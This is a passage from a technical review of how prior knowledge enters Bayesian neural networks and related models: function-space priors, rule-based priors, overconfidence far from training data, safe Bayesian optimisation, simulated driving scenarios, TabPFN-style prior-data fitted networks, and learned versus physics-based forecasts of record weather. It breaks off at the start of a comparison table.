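The matrices $J_C$ and $J_i$ hold the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, at the context points and at training example $i$, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss at that example. The first term gives low probability to weight changes that would produce an implausible function, and the sum gives low probability to changes that would worsen the fit to the data. This step uses many more context points than training does. Finally, because numerical errors can inflate the variance, the method removes directions in weight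 space until the posterior variance is no larger than the prior variance at any context point.

Cinquin and colleagues tested the method on the Hawaiian carbon dioxide record from 1974 to 2024 and on ocean currents measured by drifting buoys in the Gulf of Mexico. They used a well-known combination of kernels for the carbon dioxide record, and for the currents they built known properties of fluid flow into both the kernel and the network. In the table, a higher log-likelihood is better, and confident errors lower it sharply.

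| Method | Squared error, CO₂ | Log-likelihood, CO₂ | Squared error, currents | Log-likelihood, currents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | 8.9 | −6,015 | 0.017 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary Laplace | 28.3 | −16,140 | 0.032 | −126,845 |
| Gaussian process | 35.7 | −2,124 | 0.013 | −0.51 |

The function prior clearly helped the network on both tasks, but even a good function prior does not correct a wrong assumption about noise. On the carbon dioxide task, FSP-Laplace had a quarter of the Gaussian process's squared error but a much worse log-likelihood. Cinquin and colleagues explain that all the networks underestimated the noise in the data, so their predicted uncertainty was too small.

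The prior also applies only where there are context points. In a test on a sine wave, the sampled functions were periodic within the range the context points covered. Engineers therefore need to decide in advance which inputs the network might receive.

### Turning a rule into a prior

A kernel can express smoothness or periodicity, but it is hard to see how one could express fairness or a treatment guideline. Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, accept any rule that engineers can write as a loss $\phi(w,x) \ge 0$, where zero means that the network with weights $w$ obeys the rule at input $x$. A double pendulum with friction, for instance, cannot gain energy. If $E$ is the energy of a state and $h_w(x)$ is the predicted next state, the loss is

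$$\phi(w,x) = \max\bigl(0,\ E(h_w(x)) - E(x)\bigr)$$

This loss needs no labels, so the method can learn a prior before it sees any. It starts from the usual Gaussian $p(w)$ and treats obedience to the rule at $k$ unlabelled inputs as if it were an observation:

$$p(w \mid \phi) \propto p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\exp\left(-\frac{\phi(w,x_i)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

The number $\tau$ sets how strict the prior is. With $\tau = 0.1$, a network that breaks the rule by 0.2 at one input has its probability multiplied by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. If it breaks the rule by that much at ten inputs, the factor is about two in a billion. The method then uses variational inference to find a Gaussian close to this distribution. This Gaussian, which keeps some of the correlations between weights, becomes the prior for ordinary Bayesian training on labelled data.

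Sam and colleagues compared this prior with the standard Gaussian one on three tasks, using small networks. The first was the pendulum task. The second was to recognise handwritten digits with a background patch that helped predict the label during training but was misleading in testing. The rule for this task was to ignore background pixels, and the loss measured how much the prediction depended on them. The third was to predict whether intensive care patients would receive treatment for low blood pressure, with guidelines such as treating anyone with high lactate and low bicarbonate. In the table, AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a treated patient above an untreated one.

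| Task | Measure | Standard prior | Rule-based prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Accuracy | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Digits | Rule violation | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| Intensive care | AUROC | 0.6981 | 0.6983 |
| Intensive care | Rule violation | 0.1624 | 0.1619 |
| Pendulum | Prediction error | 0.0036 | 0.0041 |
| Pendulum | Rule violation | 0.032 | 0.0025 |

The pendulum predictions broke the energy rule far less, but their average error was slightly larger. Sam and colleagues point out that the 18,000 labelled examples were already enough for accurate predictions. In a separate test on employment data, the networks sampled with a fairness prior treated Black and white people more equally without losing accuracy.

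The intensive-care result is the most worrying for safety. Before training on labels, networks drawn from the rule-based prior had an average violation of 0.0006, against 0.29 for the standard prior. After training, the average violation was practically the same for both. The labelled data had apparently overridden the guideline, perhaps because many patients in the records met its conditions but did not get the treatment.

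A prior of this kind is specific to one network design, but Sam and colleagues found ways to transfer it to a larger network by matching the two networks' outputs on unlabelled inputs. A hospital could therefore, in principle, share a prior without revealing the patient data behind its rules.

### When the data override the prior

The intensive-care result follows from Bayes' rule. The log-likelihood is a sum over the training examples, so it grows with the dataset, while the log-prior stays the same size. Suppose a misleading shortcut has a log-prior 20 lower than the correct rule's but raises the log-likelihood by 0.01 per example. With 1,000 examples the gain is only 10, so the posterior still favors the correct rule. With 60,000 examples the gain is 600, and the posterior strongly favors the shortcut.

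In *Towards Knowledge-augmented Bayesian Deep Learning For Computer Vision* (CVPR 2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues try to prevent this in two stages. They first train the network to obey the rule without any labels. A network can do so trivially by giving the same output for every image, so another penalty keeps the outputs for different images about as far apart as the network's internal descriptions of them. They use a Laplace approximation around the result as the prior.

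The other stage trains on labels and adds a penalty to the loss for each training image:

$$\alpha\,\phi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\phi^2$$

After each round of training, the method raises $\alpha$ in proportion to the remaining violation. It also doubles $\beta$ if the average squared violation has not fallen by at least 30%. The penalty therefore keeps growing as long as fitting the data makes the network violate the rule.

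On the digits with misleading patches, Ma and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rule only, no labels | 12.9% |
| Fixed penalty | 85.7% |
| Fixed penalty, starting from the rule-based network | 86.4% |
| Adaptive penalty, without the rule-based prior | 98.33% |
| Adaptive penalty and rule-based prior | 98.37% |

The prior added almost nothing here. Ma and colleagues credit the adaptive penalty for the accuracy gap between their method and the fixed-penalty baseline, but accuracy had already reached 97.5% after the first of five rounds, so repeated tightening explains little of the gap. Some of it may come from averaging, since their method averages five networks and the baseline appears to use only one. Tightening did reduce violations, from 0.094 after the first round to 0.010 after the fifth.

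Ma and colleagues argue that using the rule in both stages does not count the same evidence twice, because the stages solve different problems. But the adaptive penalty is not a belief in the usual Bayesian sense, because it enforces the rule more strictly when data conflict with it, whereas Bayesian updating would make the rule less probable. Stricter enforcement helps if the conflict comes from a misleading patch, but does harm if the rule is wrong.

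### Whether function priors detect unfamiliar inputs

A rule covers only the errors that its designers thought of. To guard against other errors, a prior would need to make the network uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, but ordinary ReLU networks can be highly confident about them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves further from the training data in almost any direction.

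Far enough out, the input stays within a single linear piece of the function, so the difference between two classes' scores grows in proportion to distance. If it grows by 0.1 per unit, a two-class network is 73% confident at a distance of 10, 99.3% at 50 and 99.995% at 100. The only exception is a piece on which two classes have exactly the same slope, which is very unlikely after normal training. Rejecting low-confidence cases therefore does not help. Hein and colleagues also show that a classifier built from squared-exponential bumps around the training points approaches equal probabilities for all classes far from those points.

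Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a Gaussian distribution over the weights removes this unlimited growth in confidence, even if it covers only the last layer. Very far from the data, each sampled network is almost certain, but different weights give different slopes, so the networks can predict different classes. Suppose the slope has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Then 84% of the networks predict one class and 16% the other, and the average confidence levels off near 84%. With a standard deviation of 0.02, however, it levels off above 99.9999%. The remedy is therefore partial, because it works well only if the posterior leaves enough variation in the weights.

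Both theorems concern inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Realistic shifts are also often small. In the sleep recordings described earlier, a last-layer Laplace approximation was no better than the MAP network at detecting unfamiliar recordings.

Christian Henning, Francesco D'Angelo and Benjamin Grewe raised a more basic objection in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021). They studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible, so approximation error could not explain the results. With the kernels produced by common network designs, uncertainty did not track where the training data lay. Smaller networks sampled with HMC behaved similarly. Whether a Bayesian network detects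 unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on its prior over functions.

The functions that remain plausible after seeing the data may all agree at an input that is nothing like the data. If the only possible functions are straight lines through the origin, one noise-free measurement at $x=1$ fixes the slope, and the forecast at $x=1{,}000$ has no uncertainty. The periodic kernel's forecast for the year 2126 is just as certain. If the true function is a line through the origin, the certainty at $x=1{,}000$ is correct, and a prior whose forecasts always become uncertain far from the data would waste useful knowledge.

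A squared-exponential kernel produces uncertainty away from the data, but distance is a poor measure of familiarity for images. If each pixel in a small greyscale image of 784 pixels changes by a tenth of a length-scale, the squared distance is 7.84 and the correlation falls to 0.02. The prior would treat a slightly brighter copy of a training image as almost unrelated to it. A longer length-scale avoids this but makes small, important changes harder to detect. Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to find good function priors for such inputs.

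Their detection tests show how much the results depend on the context points. They trained networks on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, then used a threshold on the networks' uncertainty to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The context points were either random images or handwritten Japanese characters.

| Method | Detection accuracy, digits | Detection accuracy, clothing |
|---|---|---|
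| FSP-Laplace, Japanese characters | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| FSP-Laplace, random images | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary Laplace | 90.7% | 80.1% |
| MAP | 88.9% | 79.4% |

With random images as context points, the function prior was no better than ordinary Laplace. The large gains came from using real images outside the training set, which gave the method examples of possible unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues propose a related remedy that does not use a Bayesian prior. They train the network to give every class equal probability on noise images, including versions altered to make it as confident as possible. This also lowered its confidence on unrelated real images.

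A network can follow a rule more closely without getting much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues used the rule that removing the colour from a photograph should not change the prediction. Compared with a Gaussian prior, their full method cut violations by about two-thirds but raised the AUROC for telling house numbers from the familiar photographs only from 86.3% to 87.3%. The adaptive penalty alone enforced the rule almost as well but lowered the AUROC to 83.5%.

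### Priors as safety certificates

In robotics, engineers have used a function prior to decide which experiments are safe to run. Suppose an engineer tunes one setting $a$ of a flying robot's controller, and a performance $f(a)$ below 0 means a crash. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from a setting known to be safe and uses a Gaussian process to extend the safe range step by step. Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause later used a modified version to tune the controller of a real quadrotor.

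In a simple version, the algorithm tests a setting only if

$$\mu(a) - b\,\sigma(a) \ge 0$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the posterior mean and standard deviation and $b$ sets the margin of safety. Take the earlier example, in which the one measured setting has a performance of 2, and let $b = 2$. The condition holds up to 0.83 length-scales away. Each new measurement reduces the uncertainty nearby, which can make further settings eligible.

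The certificate's reliability depends on the kernel. If the engineer assumes a length-scale of 2 when the true value is 1, the algorithm approves settings up to 1.67 away. Under the correct prior, performance at that distance has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.97, so the chance of a crash is about 30%. If the engineer had used the correct length-scale, the chance at the edge of the resulting approved range would have been 2.3%.

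SafeOpt's formal guarantee does not treat the true function as a random draw from the prior. It assumes that the function's kernel norm, the same quantity that FSP-Laplace penalises, is at most some number $B$. With a prior mean of zero and noise-free measurements, this gives

$$|f(a)-\mu(a)| \le B\,\sigma(a)$$

so $b = B$ is a safe choice, and noise makes the required margin larger. If $B$ is 5 instead of 2, the approved range in the example shrinks from 0.83 to 0.39.

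In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Christian Fiedler and colleagues object that engineers have no practical way of knowing $B$ for a real robot. Measurements cannot determine it because, as Cinquin and colleagues note for their context points, an estimate of the norm from finitely many points is never above the true value, and the function may vary sharply between those points. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that software for these methods typically sets the margin by a rule of thumb, which invalidates the guarantee.

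One of their remedies is a version of SafeOpt that calculates the margin properly, but it still needs $B$. Another, LoSBO, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. It relies on a maximum slope $L$ and a maximum measurement error $e$, and approves a new setting $a'$ if some earlier setting $a$ with measured performance $y$ satisfies

$$y - e - L\,|a'-a| \ge 0$$

The Gaussian process only helps choose which approved setting to test next, so a bad kernel can waste experiments but cannot cause a crash. In simulations on several types of function, LoSBO was safe and found better settings than existing methods.

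A maximum slope has a plain physical meaning, so an engineer is more likely to know it than a kernel norm. It is still prior knowledge that a finite number of measurements cannot confirm. With $y = 2$, $e = 0.2$ and $L = 1.5$, the algorithm approves settings up to 1.2 away from the measured one. If the true slope can reach 3, the robot could crash at any setting more than 0.6 away.

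## Prior knowledge supplied as data: simulation, synthetic tasks and pretraining

Engineers can often produce examples more easily than they can write their knowledge as a formula, which equivariant layers, loss penalties and kernels all require. For example, nobody has an equation for how a car should react when an oncoming driver drifts into its lane, but engineers can simulate the situation many times and train a network on the results.

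### Augmentation

Engineers can use data augmentation, such as the rotated molecules described earlier, to show a network what it should ignore. An engineer who adds mirror images of street photographs with unchanged labels is asserting that a mirrored pedestrian is still a pedestrian. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_g\bigl[L(y_i, f_w(g\cdot x_i))\bigr]$$

where $g$ is a random alteration.

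Data augmentation assumes that transforming an input leaves its label unchanged, and, as with a built-in symmetry, this has to be true of the task. Mirroring turns a left-turn arrow into a right-turn arrow, and rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. A network trained on such copies with their original labels learns the wrong labels for them.

Augmentation also covers only changes that leave the correct label the same. Mirroring and cropping photographs of empty roads will not produce a photograph of a pedestrian. If an event is missing from the data, engineers need to simulate it.

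### Simulated collisions

*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turns recordings of ordinary driving into near-collisions. The software builds an editable 3D model of a recorded scene, picks a vehicle in it, and plans a path that would make this vehicle collide with the recording car. It then plans how the recording car could avoid the crash by steering or braking, and the network learns to imitate that maneuver. Of 1,060 attempts on 53 recorded scenes, 188 produced scenarios that passed selection and quality checks.

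They trained two existing driving networks, UniAD and SparseDrive, on 100 of these scenarios mixed with 100 ordinary scenes. They then tested each version of a network in 2,000 runs on a separate simulator, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Network | Frontal threat | Stationary obstacle | Side threat | All runs |
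|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, before | 90.2 | 33.1 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| UniAD, after | 94.0 | 23.1 | 78.4 | 65.2 |
| SparseDrive, before | 69.0 | 56.3 | 32.8 | 52.7 |
| SparseDrive, after | 50.6 | 19.7 | 14.4 | 28.2 |

SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of 18 manoeuvres, and Theocharous and colleagues added nine evasive ones. Adding them without any training raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from training on the simulated scenes. UniAD has no such set, which might explain why it gained so little, but the researchers did not test this.

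UniAD's results also show that an easier test can be misleading. When UniAD only had to propose a path through new simulated emergencies, its average distance from the reference path after three seconds fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0, and its collision rate fell from 9.6% to 3.6%. Almost none of this improvement remained when it had to drive.

SparseDrive's result may look somewhat better than it should, because Theocharous and colleagues reported the version that drove best, which came after two of the five rounds of training. It also got worse at ordinary driving, where its average distance from the human driver's path after three seconds rose from 0.95 metres to 1.62. This may be because nearly half of the training frames came from emergencies, which are very rare on real roads, although UniAD trained on the same mixture and did not get worse. Since nearly all driving is ordinary, getting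 slightly worse at it could outweigh a large improvement in emergencies.

All the simulated threats were vehicles, so training included nothing like the pedestrian in Tempe. *SPHINX* (2026) warns that retraining on generated scenarios can improve performance on a narrow set of cases without correcting the underlying weakness. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adds that generators steered towards dangerous scenarios can produce implausible scenes, and better results on such scenes may not reduce real risk.

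### Prior-data fitted networks

Simulation can also supply a complete Bayesian prior. A prior-data fitted network is trained on a very large number of small simulated prediction problems, and the simulator that generates them defines its prior.

Suppose an engineer believes that half of all pumps fail on 1% of days and the other half on 10%. The engineer simulates 20,000 pumps and trains a network to predict each day from the days before. On the first day, about 100 of the good pumps and 1,000 of the bad ones fail. Of these, about one good pump and 100 bad ones fail again the next day. The best estimate of the probability that a pump fails again is therefore $101/1{,}100$, or 9.2%. Bayes' rule gives the same probability, but the network only has to learn how often one failure follows another in the simulated records.

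In general, the simulator draws a task, generates a dataset $D$ from it, and holds back one more example $(x, y)$. A transformer $q_\theta$ receives $D$ and $x$ and returns a probability for each possible $y$. *Position* (2025) gives the training loss as

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\bigr]$$

with the average taken over simulated tasks. For any fixed $x$ and $D$, this loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence from the true posterior predictive to the network's forecast. It is smallest when the two are equal. After training, the network takes in a new dataset and returns an approximate posterior predictive in one pass, without changing its weights.

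TabPFN applies this method to tables, such as hospital records with one row per patient. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) builds TabPFN's prior from random causal graphs. To make a table, the simulator feeds random noise into the graph's starting points and passes it along the edges through small neural networks, decision trees and other functions. It then picks some points in the graph as the columns and one as the quantity to predict, and adds common defects such as missing values. Training used about 100 million of these tables and took two weeks on eight graphics cards.

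Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. On the classification tasks, it took 2.8 seconds on average and beat the strongest competing methods, even when those had been tuned for four hours. The researchers still expected decision-tree methods to do better on larger tables and on quantities that change abruptly.

*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compares a later version, TabPFN 2.5, with Gaussian processes. The table shows results for two standard test functions with ten inputs and little noise. Errors and 95% interval widths are in standard deviations of the output.

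| Function and data points | Error, Gaussian process | Error, TabPFN | Width, Gaussian process | Width, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank, 100 | 0.011 | 0.512 | 0.11 | 2.27 |
| Griewank, 400 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Rosenbrock, 100 | 0.459 | 0.379 | 1.62 | 2.02 |
| Rosenbrock, 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 | 1.19 | 0.47 |

The Gaussian process's kernel suits the Griewank function, and this explicit prior gave far more accurate predictions there than TabPFN's broad one. But TabPFN's intervals were about as wide as its errors warranted, so a user would have known not to rely on its forecasts. The Gaussian process's intervals were sometimes much too narrow. On a buckling problem with 40 data points, its typical error was 0.17 but its intervals were only 0.04 wide.

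Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the newest version, which accepts up to a million rows and ranks first on seven benchmarks. For each prediction, it averages eight forecasts from differently ordered copies of the table, a form of augmentation. One of the benchmarks includes tests on later dates and on groups missing from the training rows, such as a new hospital. Tuned conventional neural networks still led on these tests and on large tables, although TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs had widened the simulator to include tasks whose test rows come from a new group. It also gave its models the group labels on some datasets, a slight departure from the benchmark's usual procedure.

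Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models, including older versions of TabPFN, on real distribution shifts, for example by predicting voter turnout in the American South from data on other regions. They report that AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the kind of shift. They also conclude that pretraining on real tables does not make models more robust, but that comparison is unreliable because they count TabPFN as pretrained on real data. Hollmann and colleagues pretrained it only on synthetic tables, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists versions 2.5 and 3 as synthetic too.

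### Tasks that are rare in the simulator

A network can also approximate the posterior badly for tasks that the simulator rarely produces. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) used a prior for which careful sampling could estimate the correct forecasts. The network's forecasts closely matched these estimates overall, and the remaining error was concentrated in a small share of inputs.

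These inputs are probably rare under the prior, so they hardly affect the training loss. Ordinary training has the same problem with rare disasters. Simulating more data helps only slowly, since a kind of task that makes up one in ten million simulated tables would appear about ten times in 100 million.

Hülskamp and colleagues also trained several networks separately on the same prior and compared their predictions on real datasets. For one small model, increasing the training data beyond about 10,000 simulated datasets reduced disagreement only from 9.1% to 7.6% of predictions. Averaging the networks improved predictions at every model size they tested.

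### Pretrained weights as a prior

Most engineers no longer train large networks from scratch. They take a network pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tune it on their own data. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point, so extensive training can erase much of what the network learned in pretraining.

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, turn them into a prior instead. They approximate the posterior from pretraining by a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, using SWAG, and then minimise

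$$-\log p(D \mid w) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}(w-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(w-\mu)$$

They can also sample from the corresponding posterior. This penalty pulls the weights towards their pretrained values, rather than towards zero as weight decay does. The pull is strongest in directions that pretraining determined precisely. The output layer is new, so it gets an ordinary Gaussian prior.

The factor $\lambda$ widens the prior. Pretraining on millions of images can leave very little uncertainty about the best weights for that task, but the new task may need different ones. If a weight has a pretrained value of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, moving it to 4 lowers the log-probability by 50 when $\lambda = 1$ and by only 0.5 when $\lambda = 100$. In tests on small photographs, making the prior too narrow hurt accuracy much more than making it too wide. A full Bayesian average was more accurate than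 a single network, and the learned covariance worked better than giving every weight the same variance.

*On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (Rensmeyer, Kramer and Niggemann, 2025) uses a simpler version for the force models that run molecular simulations. The prior is centred on the pretrained weights and has the same small variance for every weight, because the covariance would have to come from the original pretraining. The method samples eight networks from the posterior and measures uncertainty by how much the networks' energy predictions differ. If the chance of an error above a chosen limit exceeds 5%, the simulation pauses for a slow but accurate quantum-mechanical calculation, and the result is added to the training data.

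For a simulated ethanol molecule, the limit was 0.5 kilocalories per mole, slightly less than the typical thermal energy at room temperature. On 150 randomly chosen arrangements of the atoms, the fine-tuned networks had a typical error of 0.14, compared with 0.96 for the original network, and exceeded the limit once. The method also relied on calculations more often during rare events. In the first three picoseconds, one kind of change in the molecule's shape took up 5% of the time but prompted 16% of the calculations.

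The eight networks' predictions could agree and still be wrong. In a simulation of a crystal, some errors were large even though the estimated uncertainty was low. In another material, the typical error was about twice the networks' disagreement, so Rensmeyer and colleagues rescale the uncertainty using the errors found so far. They deliberately overestimate the uncertainty at first, because an overconfident model would no longer trigger the calculations that could reveal its errors.

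Engineers can also pretrain part of a network on samples from a chosen prior and then freeze it. Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues did this with samples from a Gaussian process in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025). In a simulated drug search, their method took a fifth as many testing rounds as a simpler strategy to find a molecule as good as that strategy's best. But the test favoured their method, because a Gaussian process had also generated the potencies of most of the molecules.

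### Events outside the simulated range

Suppose a real pump fails every other day. After 20 failures in 40 days, exact Bayesian updating with the engineer's prior still gives a 90% chance that the pump will work tomorrow, because no simulated pump fails on more than 10% of days. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) describes such forecasts as "confidently wrong". A trained network might give a different answer, but not necessarily a better one, because its training data almost certainly included no such record. Even a bad simulated pump has only about two chances in ten billion of failing 20 times in 40 days.

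Hülskamp and colleagues separate three sources of error in real use: having few data about the new task, the network's imperfect approximation, and differences between real tasks and the prior. More pretraining on the same simulator reduces only the approximation error. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that when the real task lies outside the prior, the network may give more weight to simulated tasks whose inputs resemble the real ones, even if their labels fit the real data worse.

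Pretraining on real data has a similar limit. A weather model trained on data without strong storms has no examples of them to learn from. Several networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can also share the pretrained model's mistakes and therefore agree on wrong predictions.

The obvious fix is to simulate a wider range of pumps. If 1% of the simulated pumps fail every other day, the forecast after 20 failures in 40 days becomes almost exactly 50%. In this case, the change adds only a small error if no such pumps exist. After a failure on the first day, the forecast of another rises from 9.2% to 12.6%, which is slightly too high.

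In *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, Huang, Lee and He (2026) train a neural network to help researchers supplement small medical studies with data from older ones. The network trains on pairs of studies from a wide-ranging simulator, some compatible and some badly mismatched. When patients' outcomes differed between the studies but their other characteristics did not, the network's average error was about 0.15 for a true effect of 1, compared with 0.66 to 0.96 for three established methods. The established methods did better when the studies were compatible. The test included only mismatches within the training simulator's range, so the results do not show how the network performs outside it.

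Their example with real patients is less convincing. Among people with mild cognitive impairment, 38% of an earlier group developed dementia within about two years, compared with 17% of a later group. The network estimated the later group's log-odds of dementia at −1.60, with a standard deviation of 0.86, and the observed value was −1.58. But the simulator had drawn these log-odds uniformly between −3 and 0, a prior with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The network had apparently learned almost nothing from the patients, and its estimate was close mainly because the prior was centred near the right answer.

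Engineers can also check whether real data look like the simulated data. Huang and colleagues suggest comparing summaries such as averages, the relation between patients' characteristics and outcomes, and the overlap between the two groups. If the simulator rarely produces values like the real ones, the analyst should distrust the result. Disagreement between separately trained networks is another warning sign that can be measured without labels. Hülskamp and colleagues found more disagreement on datasets outside the prior's range, though this check cannot reveal errors that all the networks share.

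Either check would probably flag the pump that fails every other day. But a pump with a hidden crack may run for 40 days without a failure, just like most of the good pumps in the simulator. No comparison with the simulated records would flag it, and the forecast chance of failure the next day would be about 1.2%.

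## Weather records: physical equations against learned forecasts

Weather forecasting allows a direct test of strong prior knowledge, because two kinds of model predict the same events. One kind solves the equations of atmospheric motion, which hold even in a record heatwave. The other learns from about 40 years of past weather. If the equations prevent errors on events missing from the data, physics-based models should do better at forecasting record-breaking weather.

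### Physical, learned and hybrid models

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid. It starts from an estimate of the current wind, temperature, pressure and moisture, calculates how they will change over a short time step, and repeats. It also uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes too small for the grid, so it is not pure physics. The leading example is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Small errors in the starting estimate can grow into very different weather, so ECMWF also runs 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 10 of them predict temperatures above 40°C, the forecast probability of exceeding 40°C is 20%. Forecasters call these repeated runs of one model an ensemble, a term that in deep learning often means a set of separately trained networks.

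A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network that takes the state of the whole atmosphere, $x$, and predicts its state one step later:

$$x(t+\Delta t) = f_w(x(t))$$

A learned model usually predicts the weather 6 to 24 hours ahead in one step, and makes longer forecasts by feeding its output back in. Most learned models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, so learned models receive physical knowledge through their training data, but nothing in their design enforces it.

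NeuralGCM combines the two approaches. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes a solver that computes large-scale motion and heat from the equations and a network that predicts the effects of clouds, radiation, rain and other processes the solver cannot resolve. The solver is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the network on the errors of the combined forecast. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) describes a later version trained on satellite measurements of rain. That version simulated rainfall extremes much more accurately than traditional climate models and stayed stable for decades of simulated time. But the developers had to train several copies from different random starts and keep the most stable one, so the equations did not guarantee stability.

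### Training without major cyclones

One way to test a learned model on unseen events is to delete them from its training data. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the data. A control version lost a random quarter of the data but kept the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random starts and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

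The control version forecast these storms fairly well. The version without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals, whereas a Category 5 storm in this dataset falls below 970. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken.

The model's forecasts also gave no sign that they were unreliable. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran five separately trained networks from 51 starting points each. All 255 forecasts had the storm weakening at first, when it was about to intensify rapidly. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem either, since the versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones.

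The training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals. These examples didn't help, probably because those storms work differently. Very low pressure comes with very strong wind in a tropical cyclone, but the link is much weaker in storms at higher latitudes.

Training on strong cyclones in one ocean did help the model forecast them in another. Sun and colleagues trained more versions of the model, removing strong storms from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, then tested each version on Category 5 storms in that basin. These versions forecast that every storm would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hectopascals. They were usually less accurate than the model trained on all the data, but were about as accurate for 3 of the 13 Pacific storms.

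It is natural to ask whether a physical constraint would have prevented the failure. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a cyclone approximately obey the gradient-wind balance:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here $V$ is the wind speed at distance $r$ from the centre, $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ is gravity and $f$ depends on latitude. At 50 kilometres from the centre and a latitude of 20 degrees, the surface must rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre for a wind of 50 metres per second, and by about 1.4 metres per kilometre for a wind of 25 metres per second.

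FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre to a similar extent whether or not the training data included strong cyclones, so the violation doesn't explain why only one version failed. Enforcing the balance, for instance with a penalty like those in physics-informed networks, might not help much, because a weak storm can satisfy it as well as a strong one.

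### Physics-based forecasts of record weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on real records. It compares the physics-based model HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. A value counted as a record if it was beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. The year 2020 had about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, although a single heatwave can set records at many neighbouring grid points.

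The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES was better for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest for short forecasts. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

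Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to physical equations, which still apply outside the range of past weather. They expect learned models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble, because those models train on the same data.

### How the choice of score decides the ranking

Part of the learned models' apparent failure comes from their training objective. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme.

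Suppose a town's record high is 40°C. On 80 of 100 days, the temperature is certain to be 36°C. The other 20 days have a weather pattern that leads to 42°C half the time and 36°C otherwise, and no model can predict which. Ten days therefore break the record. The table compares three ways to forecast the 20 uncertain days. The forecast for the other 80 days is always 36°C.

| | Forecast the average | Always forecast a record | One random simulation |
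|---|---|---|---|
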